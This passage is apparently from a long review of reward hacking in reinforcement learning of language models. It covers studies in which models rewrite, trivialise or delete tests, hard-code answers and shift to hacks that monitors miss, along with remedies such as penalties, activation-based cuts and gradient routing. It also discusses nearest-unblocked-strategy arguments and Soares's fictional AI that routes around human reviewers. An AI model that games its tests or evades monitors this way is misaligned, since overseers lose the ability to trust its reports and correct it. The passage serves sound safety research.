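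Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that runs the tests. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3.0. They simulated a monitor by randomly flipping 10% of the correct labels, so that its mistakes followed no pattern the model could exploit. With this monitor, they estimated an expected reward of 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, given that the model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking began to increase sharply.

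Both figures are consistent with a penalty of 3.0. A hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, a hack earns more than an honest attempt (1.4 versus 0.65). The two earn the same when the monitor is right 82.5% of the time.

Whether a penalty deters hacking depends as much on the model's ability to solve the task honestly as on the monitor. With the 90% monitor and a solve rate of 20%, an honest attempt and a hack are both worth 0.8, and below that rate the hack is worth more. The same penalty can therefore deter a model that is good at the task but not one that is bad at it. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training reduced hacking, both with and without a monitor.

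These sums treat p as fixed. Against a real monitor, a policy can also lower p by switching to hacks that the monitor misses.

### A limit on average cost

Instead of choosing a price, developers can choose how much of the unwanted behaviour they will accept. They then maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

For example, C could be 1 for each attempt that uses the shortcut and 0 for any other, with d set at 0.05. The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract λC from the reward, where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust λ during training:

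λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ still sets how heavily the shortcut is penalised, but the algorithm finds its value. λ rises when the shortcut is more common than the limit allows and falls when it is rarer.

The shortcut earns a reward of 10 and the safe action earns 6, so the agent always takes the shortcut when λ starts at 0. The average cost is then 1, which is 0.95 above the limit, so each update raises λ by 0.95η. Once λ passes 4, the shortcut's reward minus its penalty falls below 6, and the agent switches to the safe action. The cost drops to 0, and each update lowers λ by 0.05η until the shortcut is again the better choice. In the long run, λ stays near 4 and the agent takes the shortcut 5% of the time, for an average reward of 6.2, compared with 6 for always taking the safe action.

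The agent uses up the whole allowance because each permitted shortcut adds 4 to its reward. The limit applies only to the average, so the best policy within it is to take the shortcut on the tasks where it adds the most reward, possibly every time. A coding agent could stay under a 5% limit while editing the tests on all of the hardest bugs.

Setting d to 0 removes the allowance, so λ can never fall. If the monitor sometimes flags honest work, λ keeps rising because the measured violations never reach 0. This gives the agent a growing incentive to avoid anything the monitor might flag, including legitimate solutions.

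In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use an adaptive multiplier to repair language models that have learned to exploit a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. They first infer what reward the language model seems to be maximising by comparing its answers with those it gave before reward training. They then split this inferred reward into features and pick out those that contribute unusually strongly on roughly 100 to 500 examples of known hacks. They treat the combined contribution of these features as the cost, typically cap it at 10–20% of its original level, and retrain the model to maximise the rest of the inferred reward.

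In a synthetic test where the true reward was known, ordinary training reached a true reward of 3.52, and the reward model overestimated it by 1.86. The constrained method, which adapts a penalty on features linked to hacking, raised the true reward to 4.35 and cut the overestimate to 0.45. In another test, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.8%. A fixed penalty on the same features did about as well, with a true reward of 4.38 and a refusal rate of 8.2%, so the main advantage of the adaptive penalty is that it needs no manual tuning. Beigi and colleagues write that the method guarantees hacking stays below the limit once training converges, but the guarantee covers only the features they identified, and a hack that activates none of them is not penalised.

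### The charge for leaving the reference model

Developers who train language models by reward often add a second charge, for departing from a reference model. This is usually the model as it was before reward training. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Write π₀(y) for the reference model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) for the trained policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward after any penalties. Training then tries to maximise

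Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. At the maximum, no such shift can bring a gain, which means that the marginal value of probability is the same for every answer:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Beigi and colleagues rely on this formula to infer a reward from behaviour, since it implies that the reward can be read off from how much more likely each answer has become.

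Z cancels when two answers are compared, so the odds of the shortcut against the honest answer are the reference odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the shortcut's reward minus the honest answer's. Suppose the reference model takes the shortcut with probability 0.3 and gives the honest answer with probability 0.7, both earn the same reward before any penalty, and β is 0.1. A penalty of 0.5 on the shortcut multiplies its odds by exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.0029, so the policy takes the shortcut 0.29% of the time.

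| Extra reward for the shortcut | Penalty | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.29% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |

In the last row, the shortcut earns 0.5 more than honest work, perhaps because the honest solution often fails. The same penalty only cancels this benefit, so the policy takes the shortcut 30% of the time, as often as the reference model did. An evaluation that used only tasks like those in the second row would find almost no shortcuts and miss this behaviour.

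The penalty offsets the reference model's preference for the shortcut without erasing it. The 0.3 remains a factor in the formula, so no finite penalty can reduce the shortcut's probability to zero. If the developers drop the penalty and train to the new optimum, the probability returns to 30%. They could prevent this by using the model trained with the penalty as the new reference, which would keep the probability at 0.29% if rewards were equal. But if the shortcut then earned 0.5 more reward, its probability would still return to 30%, because the benefit would exactly cancel the penalty's effect on the odds.

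The formula gives only the output probabilities of a fully optimised policy. It has no term for the network's internal features, so the same 0.29% could come from a disposition that training masked or one that it largely removed. It also doesn't describe how the policy changes during training, and a real run may stop long before the optimum.

### A hack that failed, disappeared and came back

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed that route in two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion). They trained both with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, using the same rewards as in the Wong experiment. The models could rewrite the test function, although no prompt suggested it. With β at 0.001, an extra reward of 0.01 would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000 at the optimum, so the KL penalty offered little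 protection against a hack that increased reward.

For about the first 10 training steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but most of them failed because the new tests contained real checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass. Between steps 10 and 25, the models largely stopped rewriting the tests and attempted legitimate solutions, with little success. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting, but now they replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This version soon dominated. Both models went through the same three phases in runs with five different random seeds.

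Nobody had penalised the early hacks; they became rare because they earned no reward, much as the Q-learning agent stopped taking a shortcut that was no longer rewarded. A developer checking the model around step 20 would have seen mostly honest attempts and might have concluded that it had lost its tendency to hack the tests. The print-statement version may have been a new discovery, so the rebound doesn't clearly show that an old disposition survived. But it does show that hacking can decline simply because of the current rewards.

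Wu and Tang argue that models return to hacking because reward for honest solutions is scarce. When they trained on easy and medium problems instead, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests, while Llama, which solved fewer, did go back. They also capped how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and lowering the cap from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase in both models.

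A hack that always works earns 3.5, which is more than honest work earns on average at any solve rate below 100%. Phi could therefore have earned more by hacking the easier problems than by solving them honestly. A likelier explanation for its honesty is that a correct honest solution also earned 3.5, so hacks had little advantage for GRPO to reinforce in groups with many such solutions. Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which helped them develop the better hack. The cap experiment fits this suggestion less well, because hacking returned sooner when there was less learning from correct answers.

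Wu and Tang then tested several remedies, measuring the hack rate when the model could change the test function and the honest solve rate when it could not. One remedy penalised attempts that another language model judged to exploit the evaluator. Two more computed a "shortcut score" from the model's internal activations and reduced the reward of attempts whose shortcut score was above their group's average. Another left the reward alone and removed the shortcut pattern from the activations while the model wrote its training attempts, but hack rates were still 72.3% for Phi and 53.4% for Llama.

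| Training | Phi: hack rate | Phi: honest solve rate | Llama: hack rate | Llama: honest solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut score, subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut score, proportional cut in reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests closed throughout training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

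The proportional cut was the most effective remedy, probably because it can make a hack earn less than a failed honest attempt. It multiplies the reward by 1 − ασ, where α sets the strength of the cut and σ lies between 0.5 and 1 for any attempt with an above-average score. At α = 1, a hack keeps up to half its reward, and Phi still hacked 84.0% of the time. At α = 2, the setting in the table, the multiplier lies between −1 and 0, so the hack's reward of 3.5 becomes zero or negative, while a failed honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling. The hacking rate fell to 24.9%, and larger values of α reduced it little further.

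Subtraction was weaker than the proportional cut. With the same α, an attempt one standard deviation above its group's average score loses 2 points. A successful hack with that score keeps 1.5 points, still three times what a failed honest attempt earns. Wu and Tang give a compatible explanation, that the proportional cut takes the most from the high-reward hacks that drive the collapse.

Even the best remedy left hack rates of 15–25%, far above those of models trained with restricted access to the tests. One possible reason is that the penalty depends on how each attempt's shortcut score compares with the group average. If every attempt in a group is a hack, roughly half score below average and receive no penalty. The experiment also used small models and a test function deliberately left open. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their remedy.

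### Partial penalties when honest work is possible

A penalty can work even if the hack still earns a net reward, provided that honest work earns more. This seems to have happened in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where a model plays an arithmetic game, combining given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. Because the arithmetic is easy to check, the experimenters also know the true reward, which is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem.

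They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every example that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks. Reward training then amplified the habit, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. They used this model to compare four kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Effect on hacking | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack | Below 20%; larger penalties worked better | Recovered and kept improving |
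| Forbid test changes in the prompt | Below 20%, and faster than with penalties | Near 40% with the milder wording, zero with the stricter |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Remove the hacks from the fine-tuning data | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to use the loophole to the training prompts and removes it after training. The low hack rate under the stricter prompt is weak evidence that the prompt discourages hacking, because the model also stopped solving the problems.

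The penalties worked even though a detected hack still earned a reward of between 0.25 and 0.75. Honest work earns more reward on average only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time with a deduction of 0.25, or more than 25% of the time with a deduction of 0.75. The model could evidently learn to succeed often enough at the game, since it reached about 0.78 when trained on clean data. Detection was also certain (p = 1), because every hack in this environment involves editing a file, and a simple comparison with the original reveals the edit.

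Under GRPO, the size of a penalty matters in some groups of attempts but not in others. In a group of one hack and three honest failures, the hack's advantage is about +1.7 without a penalty. It is still about +1.7 after a deduction of 0.75, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in the same proportion as the hack's reward. Any penalty smaller than the full reward therefore has no effect in such a group.

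If one of the three honest attempts succeeds, the hack scores about +0.7 with a deduction of 0.25 and about −0.15 with a deduction of 0.75. Training therefore reinforces the hack under the smaller deduction and discourages it under the larger one, although the hack earns a positive reward in both cases. A partial penalty teaches the model to prefer solving problems that it can sometimes solve, but hacking remains the best policy on problems it never solves unless the deduction is at least 1.

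The penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues measured how often solutions that passed the visible tests did so by exploiting them, for instance by returning memorised answers. As the penalty increased, this rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The original model's rate on HumanEval was 3%, so the penalised model still cheated about five times as often as it had before this training. Another language model identified the exploits, and its agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

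Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data lowers the starting probability π₀ in the KL formula, whereas a penalty lowers the reward r. A hack still earned the full reward of 1 during the reward training that followed, so the model stayed honest only because it rarely or never tried one. This protection isn't certain, since two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reward without any fine-tuning discovered hacks.

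### What fewer violations cost in game points

The experiments described so far involve a shortcut that no developer would want. In many tasks, though, the unwanted action is also a legitimate way to reach the goal, and the agent gives something up by avoiding it. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games for studying this problem. At each step the agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list, and it earns points for achievements such as exposing a plotter. Labels on more than half a million scenes record deception, killing, theft and other violations, as well as power-seeking. Violation scores are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random scores 100.

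Pan trained an agent by Q-learning to maximise points and then added an "artificial conscience", a classifier that predicts whether an action is harmful. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the agent's estimated value for the action falls by a fixed amount. Over 30 games, the conscience reduced violations only from 108 to 106, while the agent's share of the available points fell from 35.2% to 33.3%. A fixed deduction can deter only actions whose advantage is smaller than the deduction, which may partly explain the weak effect.

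Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave the trained agent unchanged and adjust its choices as it plays. They turn its action values into probabilities, P_RL, and use a classifier to compute a second set, P_attribute, that favours actions without a chosen violation such as deception. The agent then acts on a weighted average:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

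The blend is an override because raising α shifts control of the agent's actions from its learned values alone at α = 0 to the classifier alone at α = 1.

A large enough benefit can outweigh a fixed penalty, but blending limits an action's probability however large the benefit is. For example, if the shortcut has a value of 10 and the safe action has a value of 6, converting these values to probabilities gives the shortcut 98%. If the classifier gives it 5%, an equal blend gives it about 52%, while subtracting a penalty of 5 from its value gives it 27%. If the shortcut's value rises to 100, the same penalty becomes irrelevant and the agent takes the shortcut practically every time, but the blend still gives it about 52%. However, an equal blend always leaves a harmful action at least half of its original probability.

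Mujtaba and colleagues tested this on ten games with many kinds of violation. They also ran Pan's agents on the same games:

| Agent | Points (% of available) | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

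The equal blend cut the violation score by 62, but the agent lost 14 points, nearly half its total, or about 0.23 points per unit of reduction. Moving to α = 1 cut the violation score by a further 5.4, and the agent lost another 3.7 points, or about 0.7 per unit. Training with the conscience cut the violation score by 56, and the agent lost only 2 points, or less than 0.04 per unit.

Mujtaba and colleagues correctly emphasise that their method reaches lower violation scores than the conscience and needs no retraining. On these totals, however, the equal blend commits as many violations as the random agent and scores only 3.6 points more. The method does better on the violation it targets. When the blend targeted deception, for example, the deception score fell from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the conscience. A developer who wants to stop one behaviour might accept this trade-off, especially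 if retraining is impractical.

The conscience looks far more effective in these ten games than in Pan's thirty, where it barely changed the violation score. Mujtaba and colleagues chose the games with the widest coverage of violations, and the agent trained only for points behaved much worse in them, so there was more to correct. The number of points an agent gives up by avoiding violations evidently depends heavily on the task.

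Much of that loss in points may also be avoidable. Pan estimates that 76.7% of the available points come from achievements that don't inherently conflict with moral behaviour. Since even the agent trained only for points collected about a third of the total, it could in principle have earned more while behaving better. Blending loses points partly because it is a crude method that gives the classifier the same weight in every scene, however much its choice lowers the score later in the game.

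Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the blend for agents trained with the conscience, using classifiers that favoured violations. Deception, killing and intended harm rose nearly to the levels of the agent trained only for points, while unfairness, trespassing and stealing rose much less. The researchers present this as a way to undo earlier training if its goals turn out to be wrong. The result is weak evidence that the old preferences had survived under the conscience, because classifiers that favour killing would push any agent towards killing. A better test would be to measure whether these agents, without the conscience, relearn violations faster than untrained agents learn them.

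## Why does a blocked behaviour reappear in another form?

An agent can value an action in two ways. It can use a cached value, which it has stored from past reward, as a Q-learning agent does with each entry in its table. Or it can compute a derived value when it has to choose, using a goal and a model of where each action leads. An agent can have both. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, compares learned habits to a cache of regular patterns in planning.

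Training can lower a cached value because there is a stored number or habit to change. A derived value has no stored entry, because the agent computes it again from its goal and its model whenever it considers the action.

### Three routes to a depot

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a depot, minus a penalty of 1 for going through a tunnel, 2 for an alley or 5 for the main road, so the routes are worth 9, 8 and 5. A robot that plans with a map takes the tunnel. Its developers forbid this because pedestrians can't see the robot in the dark. The robot drops the tunnel from its options and takes the next best route, the alley, which it has never used and which is just as dark. It takes the main road, as the developers had wanted from the start, only after they forbid the alley too.

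If the ban applies only on weekdays, the robot computes 10 − 1 = 9 for the tunnel on Saturday and goes back to it without having to relearn anything, however long the ban has lasted. With a penalty of 6 for each detected trip, the tunnel is worth 9 − 6q, where q is the robot's estimate of the chance of detection. The robot prefers the tunnel to the alley whenever q is below 1/6. Learning that the detectors are off at night could therefore be enough for it to start using the tunnel again at that time.

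A Q-learning robot that has only ever used the tunnel might have stored values of 9 for the tunnel and 0 for both the main road and the alley. If the developers block the tunnel, the robot has no reason to prefer either of the other routes. If it happens to try the main road first, with a learning rate of 0.1, the road's value rises to 0.5. The alley's value is still 0, so the robot keeps using the road and tries the alley only if it explores.

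| Change | Robot that plans | Q-learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Developers block the tunnel | Takes the alley at once | Tries a route and keeps to it if it pays |
| Developers lift the block | Recomputes 9 and returns | Still has a stored 9 and returns |
| Tunnel stops paying, then pays again | Returns once its model includes the change | Returns only after trying the tunnel again |

Both robots switch to another route when theirs is blocked, and return to the original when the block ends. Only the planner can pick a good substitute that has never earned it any reward.

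The planner also has no tunnel habit to remove, so the developers would instead have to change its goal, its knowledge of the tunnel, or the route scoring that makes the tunnel attractive.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, expected this kind of substitution to defeat attempts to patch an AI's goals. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why. If programmers penalise the action an AI judges best, the next-best action may be the most similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

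The entry imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy, which plans to give them heroin. The programmers subtract 100 from its score for giving heroin, so it plans to give cocaine instead. They penalise every listed drug, and it plans to research a new one. Later, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take it voluntarily. Each patch seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of something else. A forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the original reward, so an AI still pursuing that reward has reason to choose a similar behaviour.

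The argument applies only under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for actions that meet some criterion, so that when one action is blocked, the search can find a similar one. Second, the domain must be too rich for the programmers to list all the similar actions. In tic-tac-toe, they could check every square and confirm that none is nearly equivalent to the centre. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules define which final positions count as a win.

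The delivery robot does not meet the second condition, because its developers can list all three routes. A coding agent that plans would meet all the conditions. It has more ways to make a test pass without fixing the bug than its developers could list, and the tests are a proxy for correct code, which nobody has fully defined.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on Arbital that a system built to maximise something minus a list of ad hoc penalties looks doomed, but he concluded that reasonable people mostly wouldn't try to build one. Yet in the experiments described earlier, Wong and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues used a reward of this form, subtracting a penalty for detected hacks. This doesn't establish whether the trained models search for ways to maximise that reward.

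Developers can also patch an AI's thoughts. Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, describes a fictional AI that has learned to shut down deceptive thoughts, so it never asks how to get instructions past human reviewers. But it notices unexplained delays, restates them as an abstract graph problem that doesn't trigger its learned inhibitions, and finds a schedule that avoids review. Soares argues that the training doesn't change the fact that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's objectives, and that a good general reasoner may rediscover this fact by another path. The developers can't train away the reasoning steps without making the AI less useful. Soares doesn't claim that real systems will reason like the AI in his story.

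### Does reward training produce a reward-seeker?

Both arguments assume an agent that looks for ways to reach a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes a common view that this goal would be reward, arguing that training by reward does not generally make an agent care about reward. His claim covers policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, such as GRPO.

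Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in situations similar to the one in which the agent received it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting away trash. The robot was probably processing the trash and the bin at the time, so the reward strengthens something like "if there is trash in view, grab it". It doesn't strengthen plans to seize the button, because the robot had no such plans.

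Turner contrasts this with value iteration, an algorithm that starts from every rewarded state on a map and passes its value back to the states that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, an agent using value iteration will eventually travel to it. Training does not push a policy-gradient agent towards the drug if the agent never tries it.

Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. An agent's failure to explore would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly. If a monitor misses some hacks, and so only some are penalised, the match is imperfect and reward-seeking would score higher.

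Turner had already partly answered this by arguing that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward in training. The argument is weaker when the two often occur separately. He also left open what happens when training starts from a language model, which has been trained on text about reward before it receives any. He has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022.

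Byrnes considers a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that plans and has two learning processes. One improves its model of the world, and the other updates its desires to match the reward. If the second process runs for too long, the desires come to fit the reward function's mistakes too. If it stops too soon, the AI keeps whichever desires it acquired first and may apply them in strange ways to new situations.

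Stopping early may not avoid the first problem. Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is a simpler lesson than "don't get caught being misleading", and expects an AI to learn the second first because it is more directly connected to how people react. Behaviour could also change after desires are fixed, because the world model keeps learning. For example, a delivery robot whose goal never changes will still switch routes when it discovers a better one.

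These writers were not describing a particular experiment, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Argument | What happens after developers train one action away |
|---|---|
| Arbital | The AI switches to the most similar action that escapes the penalty, and does so again as its abilities grow |
| Soares | The action stays away until the AI can reach the same benefit through more abstract reasoning |
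| Turner | Other habits remain, and those that still earn reward in the same situations grow stronger |
| Christiano | A sufficiently capable model picks whatever it expects to earn the most reward after the penalty |
| Byrnes | With further updates, the AI learns to avoid detection; without them, it keeps its earlier desires |

Most of these arguments predict that undetected hacks will increase if a monitor has a blind spot, but they differ on how this happens. On Turner's account, the model has to find the undetected hack by chance and receive reward for it, perhaps many times. A planner could produce the hack without first finding it by chance or being rewarded for it.

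### A monitor that misses some hacks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with monitors that had known blind spots. The largest of these reward-training experiments used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model returns both its solution and the test that checks it.

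The model could cheat in three ways: replacing the test with a trivial one that always passes, deleting the check that it had used each number exactly once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the trivial test but no cases of the deleted check or the easier problem. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts, including 2.0% with a trivial test and 1.6% by deleting the check.

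Ward and colleagues then trained the model by reward, with a penalty for each flagged attempt. The model stopped using trivial tests but now deleted the check on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Selecting by a sensible-looking score, the training reward minus twice the detected hack rate, favoured a penalised model over the other standard treatments, although that model cheated on 28% of attempts.

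This looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, but it can happen without planning. The model was already deleting the check on 1.6% of attempts. In a group of four attempts, three might use trivial tests and one might delete the check. Without a penalty, all four earn a reward of 1, so GRPO gives each a score of 0 and none becomes more likely. With a deduction of 1 for trivial tests, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the attempt that deletes the check scores about +1.7. Repeating this many times would be enough to make deleting the check common.

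The same thing happened in much simpler settings, where planning is an even less likely explanation. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with only 135 million parameters, in six toy environments. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a small bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged every word except "indeed". The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" when there was no intervention, but settled on "indeed" when flagged answers incurred a penalty.

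Before this training, about 6% of the model's answers already contained an undetectable hack. In another environment, which rewarded needless repetition of a phrase, the starting rate was only 0.2%, or about one attempt in each batch of 512, but that was apparently enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

When training discarded flagged attempts instead of penalising them, models also ended up hacking almost exclusively in undetectable ways. Training could reinforce only the hacks that went unflagged, so the models shifted towards those even though no hack was punished.

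### A hack that training never rewarded

Another result is harder to explain as the growth of a particular rewarded hack. Ward and colleagues took models trained on Countdown-Code and tested them on LeetCode programming problems, again with an editable test file. The models could also hard-code the answers to the visible tests, but such solutions would fail the hidden ones. This hack has no equivalent in Countdown-Code, where each problem has only one case to solve.

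| Training on Countdown-Code | Hard-coded answers | Trivial tests | Replaced tests | All hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 12% |
| Reward, no intervention | 31.2% | 19.2% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Reward with a penalty | 28.8% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 39% |

The penalty almost eliminated trivial tests, even in this new environment. But the penalised models hard-coded answers about as often as models trained without a penalty, and more than three times as often as the starting model. Training on Countdown-Code could not have rewarded hard-coding directly, so it must have strengthened something broader, perhaps a tendency to satisfy the visible test by any available means. Each rate is an average over three training runs, and the hard-coding rate for the penalised models has a standard error of 10 points.

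This behaviour could come from a model that plans to pass the visible test. It could also come from a model with no such goal whose hacks share internal features, especially since the starting model already hard-coded some answers. The researchers found some evidence on this in another model, which they allowed to keep its Countdown-Code hacks. It hacked 40% of the LeetCode problems in the original format. When they changed the prompt more substantially, hard-coding persisted in one of five versions, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, its hack rate was within about 2 percentage points of the starting model's.

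A general goal of passing tests should have survived those changes better, assuming the new versions still left room to cheat. The pattern fits Turner's context-bound dispositions more closely, although the shift from editing tests to hard-coding answers shows the contexts can be fairly broad.

None of these experiments shows a model planning its switch to another behaviour. To test for this, researchers could block a model's usual hack, make available a new one that it has never used or seen rewarded, and check whether it switches before any further training. They could also tell it that the monitor is off for one task, since a planner should respond immediately. Even if the model passed these tests, researchers would have to rule out a habit learned from its original training text.

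### Letting the model hack in a removable part

Ward and colleagues' remedy is to let the model learn the hack but control where in the network it learns it. Their method, GRAFT, is a form of gradient routing, which means choosing which parameters each training example may change. They freeze the original model and add two small groups of new neurons, called adapters, to every layer. After training, they keep the "retain" adapter and delete the "forget" adapter. In Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameters.

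During training, the model attempts each problem with both adapters switched on and receives the ordinary reward, with no penalty. If the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength; otherwise it changes both adapters. The doubling keeps the total push towards flagged hacks about the same as in normal training. Without it, flagged hacks would grow more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

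The GRPO scores also need adjusting. Suppose a group contains a flagged hack and an honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and two failures with a reward of 0. The usual average over all four is 0.5, which gives the honest solution a score of +1 and each failure −1. The scores of the three attempts that train the retain adapter would then total −1, so on balance they would discourage what the model did. Ward and colleagues leave the flagged hack out of the average, which lowers it to 0.33. The honest solution then scores +1.33 and each failure −0.67, for a total of zero.

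A small share of the training uses an "anchor" environment, here LeetCode problems that the model cannot hack, with only the retain adapter switched on. This gives the retain adapter practice at working alone. The forget adapter is deleted when training ends.

On Countdown-Code, the model used trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts while it had both adapters. With one adapter deleted, it cheated in any way on 1.6% of attempts, averaged over eight runs, compared with 4.7% for the starting model and 28% for the penalised model. It also solved more problems honestly than the starting model, by about 16 percentage points according to the paper's text and 19 in one of its tables. When Ward and colleagues removed the routing by training both adapters on every attempt, the model still cheated on about 22% after they deleted one adapter, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

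Deleting the check never became common in these runs, even before the forget adapter was removed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had little to gain from other hacks while trivial tests still earned full reward. This is the same situation as the earlier group of four, but without the penalty. The result supports the view that the penalty made the substitute worth learning.

In the LeetCode test, the routed model hacked 40% of problems with both adapters and 10% without the forget adapter, close to the starting model's 12%. Removing the forget adapter therefore eliminated roughly the hacking that reward training had added, but not the model's earlier tendency to hack. The anchor problems also came from LeetCode, which probably helped, but a model trained with the same anchors and no routing still hacked about 24%.

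Routing may work even when undetected hacks keep appearing in training. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of those hacks for routing. They tested it on 99 new tasks with a prompt telling it to cheat. The routed model never cheated, while the model before fine-tuning cheated about 30% of the time and one fine-tuned without routing cheated 80% of the time. Without that prompt, most treatments had low hack rates and routing showed no clear advantage. Each treatment had a single training run.

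Preventing exploration can't explain this result, because supervised fine-tuning uses fixed examples. The forget adapter may already make the unlabelled hacks likely, so that training on them produces smaller updates to the rest of the model, or it may absorb most of the updates they produce. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for either explanation limited.

They also chose environments and monitors in which a penalty was bound to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their reward-training monitors followed simple rules, and a language model used as a monitor might have less regular blind spots. In a version of Countdown-Code where only half the problems allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as routing and needed no monitor during training.

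Routing can fail when the model can't tell which problems allow a hack. In one such sorting task, the model tried to hack every problem, so it produced no honest answers for training to reinforce, and a penalty gave slightly better results than routing on the intended task. Routing can also fail when training on the flagged hacks teaches the forget adapter too little about the unflagged ones. In an addition task with the same four bonus words, Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect, and the routed model hacked about 60% of the time.

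## Do extinguished behaviours return when the context changes?

Psychologists have studied extinction, the fading of a response that no longer earns reward, since Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs in the early twentieth century. In a Pavlovian experiment, an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. In an operant experiment, it learns that an action, such as pressing a lever, produces the outcome. Reward-trained AI agents are closer to the operant case. The Q-learning agent in the shortcut example kept more than half of the shortcut's learned value through extinction.

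Animals also keep much of what they learned. Researchers know this because they have found several ways to bring an extinguished response back.

### Forms of return

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after a delay. Pavlov repeatedly gave dogs a signal for food without the food until they stopped salivating. After a rest, they salivated at the signal again.

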